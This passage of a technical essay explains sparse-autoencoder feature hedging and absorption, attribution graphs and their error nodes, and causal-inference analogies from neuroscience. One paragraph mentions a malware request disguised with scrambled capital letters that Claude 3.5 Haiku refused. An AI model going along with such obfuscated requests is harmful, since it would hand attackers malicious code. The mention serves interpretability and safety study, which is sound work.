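| Feature 1 alone | 30% | (1, 0) |
| Both features | 10% | (1, 1) |

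The SAE has one latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty. The latent is tied, so its encoder and decoder are the same unit vector. Feature 1 is four times as common as feature 2, so one would expect the latent to point along feature 1. The SAE would then perfectly reconstruct the 30 per cent of inputs that contain only feature 1 and miss feature 2 in the 10 per cent that contain both, for an average squared error of 0.1.

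A latent tilted slightly towards feature 2 does better. If the angle of the tilt is *t*, the latent points along (cos *t*, sin *t*). It keeps the part of the activity that lies along this direction and loses the rest:

```
error with feature 1 alone = 1 − (cos t)²         = (sin t)²
error with both features   = 2 − (cos t + sin t)² = 1 − sin 2t

average error = 0.3 × (sin t)² + 0.1 × (1 − sin 2t)
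```

A tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, raises the first term by 0.003 and lowers the second by 0.020. For small tilts, the increase grows with the square of the tilt and the decrease grows in direct proportion to it, so some tilt always lowers their sum.

To find the best tilt, note that the error is smallest when the latent captures as much squared activity as possible. For a latent pointing along (*w*1, *w*2), the average squared activity it captures is

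```
0.4 × w1² + 2 × 0.1 × w1 × w2 + 0.1 × w2²
```

The coefficients are the probabilities of feature 1, of both together and of feature 2. They form the matrix [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]], and the best direction is its top eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning it. The stretch factor *s* solves

```
(0.4 − s) × (0.1 − s) − 0.1² = 0,   so s = 0.43

0.4 × w1 + 0.1 × w2 = 0.43 × w1,   so w2 = 0.30 × w1
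```

The best latent includes 0.30 of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1, which gives (0.957, 0.290) when scaled to length 1. Compared with the untilted latent, it lowers the average error from 0.1 to 0.07. The error on the common input rises from 0 to 0.08, while the error on the rarer input drops from 1 to 0.45. Squared error counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones, so training favors the tilted latent. This mixing of an untracked feature into the latent of a correlated one is called feature hedging.

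The latent's value is now 0.96 when feature 1 is on alone and 1.25 when both features are on. It would be 0.29 if feature 2 occurred alone in some new text. If the proportions in the example were reversed, with feature 1 alone in 10 per cent of inputs and both features in 30 per cent, the lean would be 0.85 and the latent would be close to an even mixture of the two features.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that in their simplified layer, the squared error of an SAE with unmixed latents plus its average number of active latents equals the average number of active features. Here that total is 0.5, and the untilted latent matches it exactly, with an error of 0.1 and activity on 40 per cent of inputs. The tilted latent is active just as often but has an error of 0.07, for a total of 0.47. Requiring unmixed latents therefore means accepting a larger error or more active latents.

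Hedging also affects how to interpret counts of novel latents. Feature 2 has a cosine of 0.29 with the tilted latent, so it would be classed as novel, although the narrow SAE already represents part of it. Adding a pure latent for feature 2 without retraining the old one would lower the error, but the SAE would overestimate feature 2 by 36 per cent whenever both features were on. Bussmann and Leask found this kind of overprediction when they combined novel latents from SAEs of many sizes. The combined SAE worked well only after they retrained its decoder.

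### Comparison with omitted-variable bias

The lean follows from nearly the same calculation as the bias in the network of A, B and C. Suppose the encoder reads feature 1 exactly and training can adjust only the decoder. The best decoder direction is then a regression of the layer's whole activity on feature 1, with feature 2 omitted. Feature 2 is on in a quarter of the inputs that contain feature 1 and in none of the others, so its slope on feature 1 is 0.25:

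```
decoder direction = feature 1 + (slope of feature 2 on feature 1) × feature 2
                  = feature 1 + 0.25 × feature 2
```

This is the omitted-variable formula, with feature 2's direction in place of the hidden unit's effect. A tied latent uses the same direction to encode and decode, so its encoder must also lean toward feature 2. Its activation then includes some of feature 2, which makes the best decoder lean slightly further, to 0.294. Repeating this step gives 0.301, and further repeats converge to the eigenvector's value of 0.303.

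The comparison does not extend to what the bias affects. In the three-unit network, the researcher measured A correctly but got its effect on B wrong. Hedging changes the measured unit itself, so every later analysis that uses the latent is affected by the mixture, including experiments that switch the latent off. The tilted latent is also the correct solution to the training problem, rather than a bad estimate of a true effect, and the mistake is labelling it "feature 1".

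### Four relationships between two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, introduced the problem and studied it first in trained SAEs with a single latent. They calculated the loss for a tied latent with the probabilities used above and found the minimum between the two features, as expected from the eigenvector. Adding a sparsity penalty didn't noticeably move the minimum.

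They then trained ordinary SAEs, with biases and separate encoders and decoders, on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was on in 25 per cent of inputs. For two on-off features, the regression slope of one on the other is the difference between the two probabilities in the table.

| Relationship | Feature 2 when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 when feature 1 is off | Slope | What the latent learned |
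|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The direction of the mixing matches the sign of the slope in every case. In the hierarchical case, feature 2's share of the latent was about a quarter of feature 1's, close to the 0.24 given by the eigenvector calculation for these probabilities.

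In the independent case, the decoder bias included feature 2's direction with a strength of 0.2, feature 2's average activity. In an SAE without a decoder bias, even independent features cause some lean, because both have average activities above zero.

A high sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. A latent with a positive component of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 is on alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. Under a hierarchy, feature 2 never occurs alone, so a positive component causes no extra firings. A negative component doesn't cause any either.

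With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered the features exactly whether they were correlated or anti-correlated, even with a low penalty. Correlation therefore doesn't harm recovery in these examples if the dictionary has enough latents for every feature.

### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for a sign of hedging that doesn't require them. If an SAE has folded a missing feature into its existing latents, giving that feature a latent of its own should pull it back out. Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

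1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 extra latents.
2. Continue training both versions on the same text.
3. For each original latent, find the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies within the space of the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract how much would lie within 64 random ones.
5. Average over the original latents.

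In the two-feature example, adding a latent for feature 2 would let the old latent return from (0.957, 0.290) to (1, 0). Nearly all of this change is along feature 2, where its projection has length 0.29. The subtraction in the fourth step matters in a real model because 64 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma 2 2B layer capture about a sixth of the length of any change.

The experiments on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b used SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536. Every SAE hedged to some degree, but narrow ones hedged much more, especially at 4,096 latents and below. Layer and the number of active latents mattered far less than width. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with a penalty on total activity, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features, as in the toy case.

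The size of the score means little by itself because the score keeps rising as more latents are added, up to about 250. The trend with width is stronger evidence, though it covers only small language models and modestly sized SAEs.

In one example of this mixing, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent responded to web page code that refers to stylesheets, the files that set a page's appearance. The existing latent that lost the largest share of the new direction responded to "rel", a piece of code that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets but also to link other files, such as icons. Stylesheet links are thus roughly a special case of what the old latent tracked, which fits the hierarchical toy example. The researchers chose the old latent because it had changed the most, so the example illustrates hedging but may not be typical.

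One objection is that the language model itself may store correlated features along overlapping directions, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives reason to expect. A latent that leans towards a correlated feature could then be representing the network accurately. The hedging degree partly answers this objection because it counts only what changes when latents are added, and an overlap in the network itself should remain.

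### Absorption in wider dictionaries

Widening the SAE reduces hedging but makes a different error more common. Give the SAE in the example a second latent, enough to represent both features. It can rewrite every input perfectly in two ways:

| | Latents on with feature 1 alone | Latents on with both features | Average number on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | First | First and second | 0.5 |
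| Absorbed | First | Second only | 0.4 |

In the second arrangement, the second latent's decoder direction is the sum of both features, so the first latent can stay off when feature 2 is present. Both arrangements have zero error, but any pressure towards sparsity favours the second. This is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. The first latent now misses a quarter of feature 1's occurrences.

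Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a gap in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the direction for starting with S, but the latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the feature. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed its starts-with-S component. The model was therefore using the feature on "short" even though the first latent was inactive.

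To measure how common absorption is, they looked at words where a linear probe could identify the first letter but the main latents for that letter stayed off. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. Absorption occurred in every language model SAE they tested and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly.

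Hedging and absorption therefore call for opposite remedies:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared error | Pressure towards sparsity |
| Features involved | Any correlated pair | A general feature and a special case of it |
| Does the dictionary track both? | No | Yes |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both lean | Encoder changes, decoder stays right |
| Worse in | Narrow SAEs | Wide SAEs |

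Absorption can also hide some of the hedging that the hedging degree is meant to measure. If the new latent in the example points along the sum of the two features instead of along feature 2, the measured change falls from 0.29 to 0.17.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why absorption is hard to train away. A general feature and its special case can't stay as separate latents in an optimal dictionary unless absorption makes the two latents mutually exclusive. The study tested 14 million pairs in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small against a condition that latents in an optimal dictionary have to meet, and found no violations. Violations increased when the SAE processed text unlike its training data. Latents fit how features occur together in the training text, much as a regression slope fits the conditions of one experiment.

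Sparsity can also remove the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for this case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single latent for fruit. In their model each specific feature is the shared direction plus a part of its own, and the own part has squared length *r*. If *k* of them are on at once, separate latents cost *k* penalties and leave no error. One shared latent costs a single penalty but loses all the own parts, an error of *k* × *r*. The shared latent is cheaper when

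```
penalty ≥ r × k / (k − 1)
```

For *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two features on and 0.67 with four. With one feature on, the shared latent is never the better choice. Specific features can therefore be missing even from a dictionary large enough to include them.

In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues found the ordering that this rule predicts among held-out families of related words. The latents' encoder and decoder directions nearly coincide, with a median cosine of 0.94. Zhang and colleagues argue that this rules out hedging as an explanation for their result, but it doesn't, because hedging tilts both directions together.

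### Nested dictionaries and their limits

Since neither a narrow nor a wide SAE avoids both errors, some researchers train several widths at once. The matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues is a single dictionary divided into nested levels. The first level might contain the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on. Each level reconstructs the activity using only the latents it contains, and training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors.

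Matryoshka training discourages absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE was wide enough to have a latent for that name. An early level of a matryoshka SAE doesn't contain the "Lily" latent, so its general latent has to keep firing on the name. On Gemma 2 2B, matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than standard ones but had a slightly larger squared error. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses the same kind of training.

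However, the first levels are themselves very narrow SAEs, so they hedge. If the first level had one latent and the inputs were those of the two-feature example, that level's error would be smallest at the same lean of 0.30. Chanin and colleagues (2025) proposed weighting each level's error separately. Hedging adds a positive component of the more specific feature to a general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one, so a suitable weight can make them cancel.

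They tested this on a general feature with three special cases, each present in 15 per cent of the inputs that contained the general one. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner level, the SAE learned nearly perfect latents. When they changed the three rates to 2, 20 and 50 per cent, no single weight worked for all three. The best, about 0.17, still left the most common special case slightly hedged into the general latent and the rarest slightly absorbed. Real features also differ in frequency, so an exact balance would probably need a separate weight for each latent.

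A variant of the matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2b used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both the standard matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several tests, including how well single latents detect known concepts. On a test of removing an unwanted concept, putting more weight on the inner levels worked better. The researchers couldn't explain why, since the 0.75 setting worked better on a closely related test.

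Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured how well current SAEs recover known features from artificial data. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, and the SAEs have 4,096 latents. They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

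Probes have the advantage of learning from labels, but their score shows that the information was present in the activity. Because the data were built with every feature as a direction, features of another kind can't explain the SAEs' errors. With stronger correlations between features, the SAEs reproduced the activity better but detected individual features slightly worse, as hedging would predict. The SAE design with the smallest squared error was among the poorer ones at finding the true features.

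A researcher therefore can't use squared error to choose an SAE with little mixing, and the other available measures are weak. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure of mixing should satisfy when the true features are unknown, then tested the common measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed. The most computationally demanding kind, in which a language model writes and scores an explanation of each latent, did worse than much simpler ones.

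## The unexplained remainder in maps of language-model computation

Squared error is a poor guide to which SAE has the cleanest latents, but researchers can study the error itself. The reconstruction error is the real activity minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. Unlike a neuroscientist, who has no data on a hidden neuron, an analyst of a language model can calculate this error exactly for every token. The result is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the layer, that gives the size of the unexplained activity but not its meaning.

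The error also doesn't exactly match the missing features. In the two-feature example, the tilted latent reconstructs an input with both features, (1, 1), as (1.19, 0.36). The error is (−0.19, 0.64), which is mostly the untracked feature 2 but also includes a negative amount of feature 1. When feature 1 occurs alone, the error is (0.08, −0.28), which includes a negative amount of feature 2 even though the input contains none.

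### How much of the error is predictable

In that example the error is a linear function of the activity, because the SAE always removes the part of the activity along one fixed direction. In a real SAE the set of active latents changes with the input, so the error can be more complicated. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the error a linear function of the activity can predict. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the function on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. It explained 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A similar function explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

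Predicting the error doesn't explain it, since the formula for a layer of Gemma 2 2B is a table of about five million weights. But the prediction splits the error into a predictable part and a remainder. In the middle layers, when Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths with the same number of active latents, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the remainder stayed about the same size. They infer that the predictable part contains features that a wider SAE would learn, and that the remainder mostly doesn't.

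Their other tests support this only modestly. A new SAE trained on the predictable part of the error left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, and one trained on the supposedly unlearnable part left 59 per cent, so the second part was only slightly harder to learn. A more thorough search for the best latents to activate reduced the total error a little but barely changed the unpredictable part. Both parts worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

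More recent work has reduced the error but not eliminated it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Their best version left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average, and around 40 per cent in the hardest middle layers. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the unexplained share by about 11 per cent, and at that rate halving it would take roughly 76 times as many latents. The widths they tested covered only a fourfold range, which is too narrow to show whether the error eventually stops shrinking.

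### Building an attribution graph

Since the error won't go away, researchers have started to include it in their maps of a model's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known method at Anthropic. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at one next token for one prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, at one layer. It can then contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
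2. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add back the error at every layer and token. Hold two things at the values they had in the original model: the attention patterns, which set how much each head reads from each earlier token, and the scaling factors that normalise activity. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
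4. Draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active latent (a feature node), each error and each likely output. The edge from one node to another is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of its direct connection to the target.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least for the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

The second step matches the original model much less closely than the third. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Even so, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these prompts to cases where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7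 per cent. The third step matches the original exactly only because it adds the missing activity back, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the output.

Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, everything between one latent and the next is linear, so each latent's activity before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge is calculated from the model's weights rather than estimated statistically. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't trace the causes of their activity inside the model.

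### A graph with a large error node

Here is an invented graph for a one-token prompt. P and Q are feature nodes, and E1 and E2 are error nodes. The output is a logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities.

```
token → P         4
E1    → P         1       P's activity = 5
token → Q         2       Q's activity = 2

P     → output    5
Q     → output   −2
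E2    → output    3       output = 6
```

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph passes through latents. For both, they first ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. The output then gets 50 per cent of its input from P, 20 per cent from Q and 30 per cent from the error node E2. The influence of one node on another is a sum over all the paths between them, as in the formula for hidden neurons.

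The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through latents. P gets 80 per cent of its input from the token and Q gets all of it, so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node it takes the share of direct input that doesn't come from errors, and it averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence on the output:

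```
completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.76
```

Ignoring signs can make an error node look less important than it is. With signs ignored, error node E2 supplies 30 per cent of the input to the output, but its contribution of 3 is half of the final value of 6.

Some statements about this graph remain true whatever E2 contains, and others don't:

| Statement | True whatever is in the error nodes? |
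|---|---|
| P directly adds 5 to the output on this prompt | Yes, it follows from P's activity and the model's weights |
| Q directly lowers the output | Yes, for the same reason |
| Nothing contributes more to the output than P | No, E2 could combine a hidden contribution of +10 with one of −7 |
| 40 per cent of the influence on the output doesn't come from the prompt | No, the model computed the activity in E1 and E2 from the prompt too |
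| Without P, the output would fall by 5 | No, hidden activity could also respond to P |

To see why the last statement fails, suppose E2 is a single feature M that the transcoder doesn't track, in a layer after P's. Three different models would then produce exactly the same graph:

| What determines M | M with P | M without P | Output without P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times P | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| The token, which gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
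| The token, which gives 8, minus P | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The graph gives 1 because the local replacement model holds the error fixed. In the first model, M is a hidden mediator, so the graph understates P's importance. In the third, M compensates when P is removed, and the output doesn't change.

This differs from the omitted-variable bias in the network of A, B and C. Hidden activity can't inflate the direct edge from P to the output, because the researcher doesn't infer that edge from correlations. But it can change the size or sign of P's total effect. P's label is a separate problem, since hedging may have mixed an untracked feature into P.

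### What the scores show

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one prompt in the 18-layer model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder for Qwen3-8B had an average completeness of 0.90 and an average replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts. Over a third of the influence on the output therefore still started at or passed through an error node.

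These figures are for full graphs, and pruned graphs explain less. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. One graph for an invented acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. They didn't score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which leave out parts they considered necessary but uninteresting.

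A higher replacement score doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. Of the four designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one that left the most variance unexplained (32 per cent) had the second-highest score. It also had the most active latents per token (452, against 360 or fewer for the others), which gave the graph more paths that avoid the error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons. If all of them are included, nothing is left over and the score is 1.0, although neurons are usually harder to interpret than latents. The score therefore measures coverage, which a researcher can raise by using more units or units that are harder to interpret.

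### The missing half of attention

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the computation that no error node represents. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read and copies information from them. An attribution graph includes the copying but takes the selection as given. Even if both scores were perfect, the graph would not show why a head read one token and not another.

The graphs made by Ameisen and colleagues don't explain why an attention head draws on one earlier word rather than another. Given a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ends in "Aunt", the model adds "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the head chose that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, but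 doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

How much an attention head reads from a token depends on the dot product of two vectors, a query computed at the token where the head is working and a key computed at the token it might read. This product can be divided among pairs of latents, one at each token. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. The query and the key also each include reconstruction error, so if latents supplied 70 per cent of each, pairs of latents would supply only 49 per cent of the product.

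*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead looks for the small number of directions in a token's activity that cause an attention head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds directions of this kind for categories of meaning and for links between items in a text, but describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

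Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training made most attention components inactive. Accounting for 90 per cent of the influence between latents then required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads did what had taken more than forty, and the time to compute a graph fell from hours to minutes. Because the graphs describe the altered model, they are only indirect evidence about the original.

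The standard tools still don't show how attention chooses tokens. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They caution that the graphs often miss latents that matter for attention, because the edges are computed with attention patterns held fixed.

### Sparse feature circuits

An earlier method also keeps error terms as nodes but treats them differently. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, to study how the models choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". For each latent and each error term, they estimated how much the model's preference would change if that node took the value it has on a sentence whose subject differs in number.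 They kept the nodes and connections with the largest average effects.

Each error node in a sparse feature circuit therefore has an estimated effect on the behaviour, averaged over many sentences. An attribution graph shows one prompt, and its edges record direct contributions. The two methods also use different scores, and both have one called completeness:

| Score | What it measures | Ideal value |
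|---|---|---|
| Replacement, in Ameisen and colleagues | Influence on the output that passes only through latents | 1 |
| Completeness, in Ameisen and colleagues | Direct input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors | 1 |
| Faithfulness, in Marks and colleagues | Performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average | 1 |
| Completeness, in Marks and colleagues | Performance that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average | 0 |

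About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half of Pythia's performance and about 50,000 for half of Gemma's. This comparison favours the sparse feature circuits, because a single error node can contain as much information as a whole layer. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing only the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage.

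The residual-stream errors were thus necessary, but the error nodes were not sufficient. When Marks and colleagues left every error node in place and removed a few latents from the circuit, the model could no longer do the task. In this case at least, the unexplained activity could not fully replace the mechanism they had found. They interpreted only small circuits by hand. The ones they describe in detail had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21, so about four-fifths of the performance depended on nodes outside them.

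### Do large error nodes mislead?

A graph fails most clearly when it consists almost entirely of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the latents related to refusal got their input. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text, and unusual prompts like this are often the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand. The researcher can at least see that such a graph has failed.

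A graph can also mislead when its error nodes are small. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged these steps into latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the wrong mechanism if the model works in steps. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their transcoder used fewer than one latent per token in the last layer, because latents from earlier layers helped reconstruct that layer's output. They cite a 2026 post in which Georg Lange and colleagues argue that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits.

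A smaller error node is not a reliable sign of a more accurate graph, so training a larger transcoder is not a sure remedy. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores, but when the researchers disturbed the activity, the local replacement model's response matched the original model's slightly less well.

There is little direct evidence on whether the size of the error nodes predicts how often a graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first, but they averaged it over 20 prompts, so the figure doesn't show whether graphs with larger error nodes were less accurate. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. Removing sets of latents chosen from the graphs corrected a model's colour habits more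 often than removing latents that were only active together, and destroyed the depicted object less often. In one of the models, the graph-based sets still destroyed a third of the objects, although the local replacement model matched the original almost exactly before any latents were removed.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the total influence of the error nodes, along with other graph statistics, as a possible signal of faulty steps in a model's written reasoning.

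### The case for partial maps

Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as a way to generate hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence, because a claim such as "this latent activates that one, which raises the probability of this word" involves only a few nodes. A researcher can test it by changing the first latent in the original model, whatever share of the graph the error nodes take up. If the prediction fails, the researcher has learned that something outside the graph matters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses such graphs to study whether models plan ahead. It computes edges for at most 7,500 latents and displays only those responsible for 80 per cent of the influence. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have also replicated and extended the method, according to a joint overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

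The defence works for claims that something is present and can be tested, but it is much weaker for claims that something is absent or that a list of causes is complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

Attribution graphs can also omit causes that their error nodes don't capture, because they show only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that are inactive when the prompt contains a familiar name. A graph of the model's answer to a question about Michael Jordan would by default omit these latents, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

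## What intervening on the measured units settles

The usual way to test a hypothesis about a network is to change one unit and see what follows. This also removes the error in the three-unit network. A normally gets most of its activity from C:

```
A = 0.8 × C + noise
B = 0.5 × C + 0.3 × A + noise
```

Suppose the researcher overrides the first line and sets A to a random value on each trial, with variance 1 as before. A's activity then contains no information about C, so the slope of C on A is 0 instead of 0.8, and the omitted-variable formula gives

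```
estimated effect = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3
```

C still drives B, but it now only adds scatter. With 100 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. This is slightly wider than the interval from passive recording (0.56 to 0.84), but it contains the true value, and the researcher doesn't need to know that C exists. With 10,000 trials, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.32.

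The result is an effective connection, and it is correct only if the researcher changed A and nothing else, which is hard to do in a brain.

### Light that reaches the wrong neurons

If raising A by one also raises C by 0.2, B rises by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the estimate is a third higher than A's direct effect of 0.3. If A had no direct effect on B, the estimate from the same experiment would be 0.1.

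Lepperød and colleagues argue that ordinary optogenetics, which lights up a whole patch of tissue, does this on a large scale. Light from an optical fibre weakens roughly with the square of the distance, while the number of neurons at that distance grows with the square. These effects would cancel if a neuron's response were proportional to the light it receives. But the electric current that light produces in a neuron rises much more slowly than the light, so distant neurons respond more than they would if the response were proportional. By this calculation, the light activates more neurons 500 micrometres from the fibre than 100 micrometres away. Measurements from an earlier experiment, in which the fibre was moved away from the recorded neurons, fit this pattern. Dimmer light doesn't solve the problem, because some distant neurons are always close to firing.

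In the simplest simulation, light activated two neurons, only one of which drove a third. With both regression and the usual correlation method, the unconnected neuron also appeared to drive the third. In larger networks with realistic light, the simpler estimates mostly reflected how reliably the light made a neuron fire, regardless of its connections.

Their remedy uses the refractory period. A neuron that fired a millisecond or two before the light pulse can't respond to it, while the other neurons respond as usual. The researcher can therefore compare the downstream neuron's firing on trials when the upstream neuron could respond and trials when it couldn't. Suppose the downstream neuron fires on 30 per cent of trials when the upstream neuron can respond and 24 per cent when it can't. Suppose also that the upstream neuron responds to 60 per cent of pulses when it can. Each upstream spike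 then raises the probability of a downstream spike by (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.60 = 0.10.

This works to the extent that the refractory moments are random, which they aren't entirely, since the state of the network affects when a neuron last fired. Subtracting the downstream neuron's firing just before the pulse removed most of the remaining bias in the three-neuron simulation. The method needs about a million pulses, or 14 hours at the simulated rate of roughly 20 per second, and its errors grew as the light reached a larger share of the network. For inhibitory connections, plain regression with the same subtraction did better. All the evidence comes from simulations, because no recording existed in which the true connections were known.

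Pushing a language model's activity along one feature's direction has a similar off-target effect on the features that overlap with it.

### Instrumental variables and the fly effectome

Light usually adds to a neuron's activity instead of replacing it. In the three-unit network this means

```
A = 0.8 × C + light + noise
```

If the light varies randomly with variance 1, A's variance rises to 2, and regressing B on A gives 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 / 2) = 0.5. The stimulation only halves the bias. But the light has no connection with C, so dividing its effect on B (0.3 per unit of light) by its effect on A (1 per unit) gives the true effect of A on B. The light is an instrumental variable, like the unit D that drove only A.

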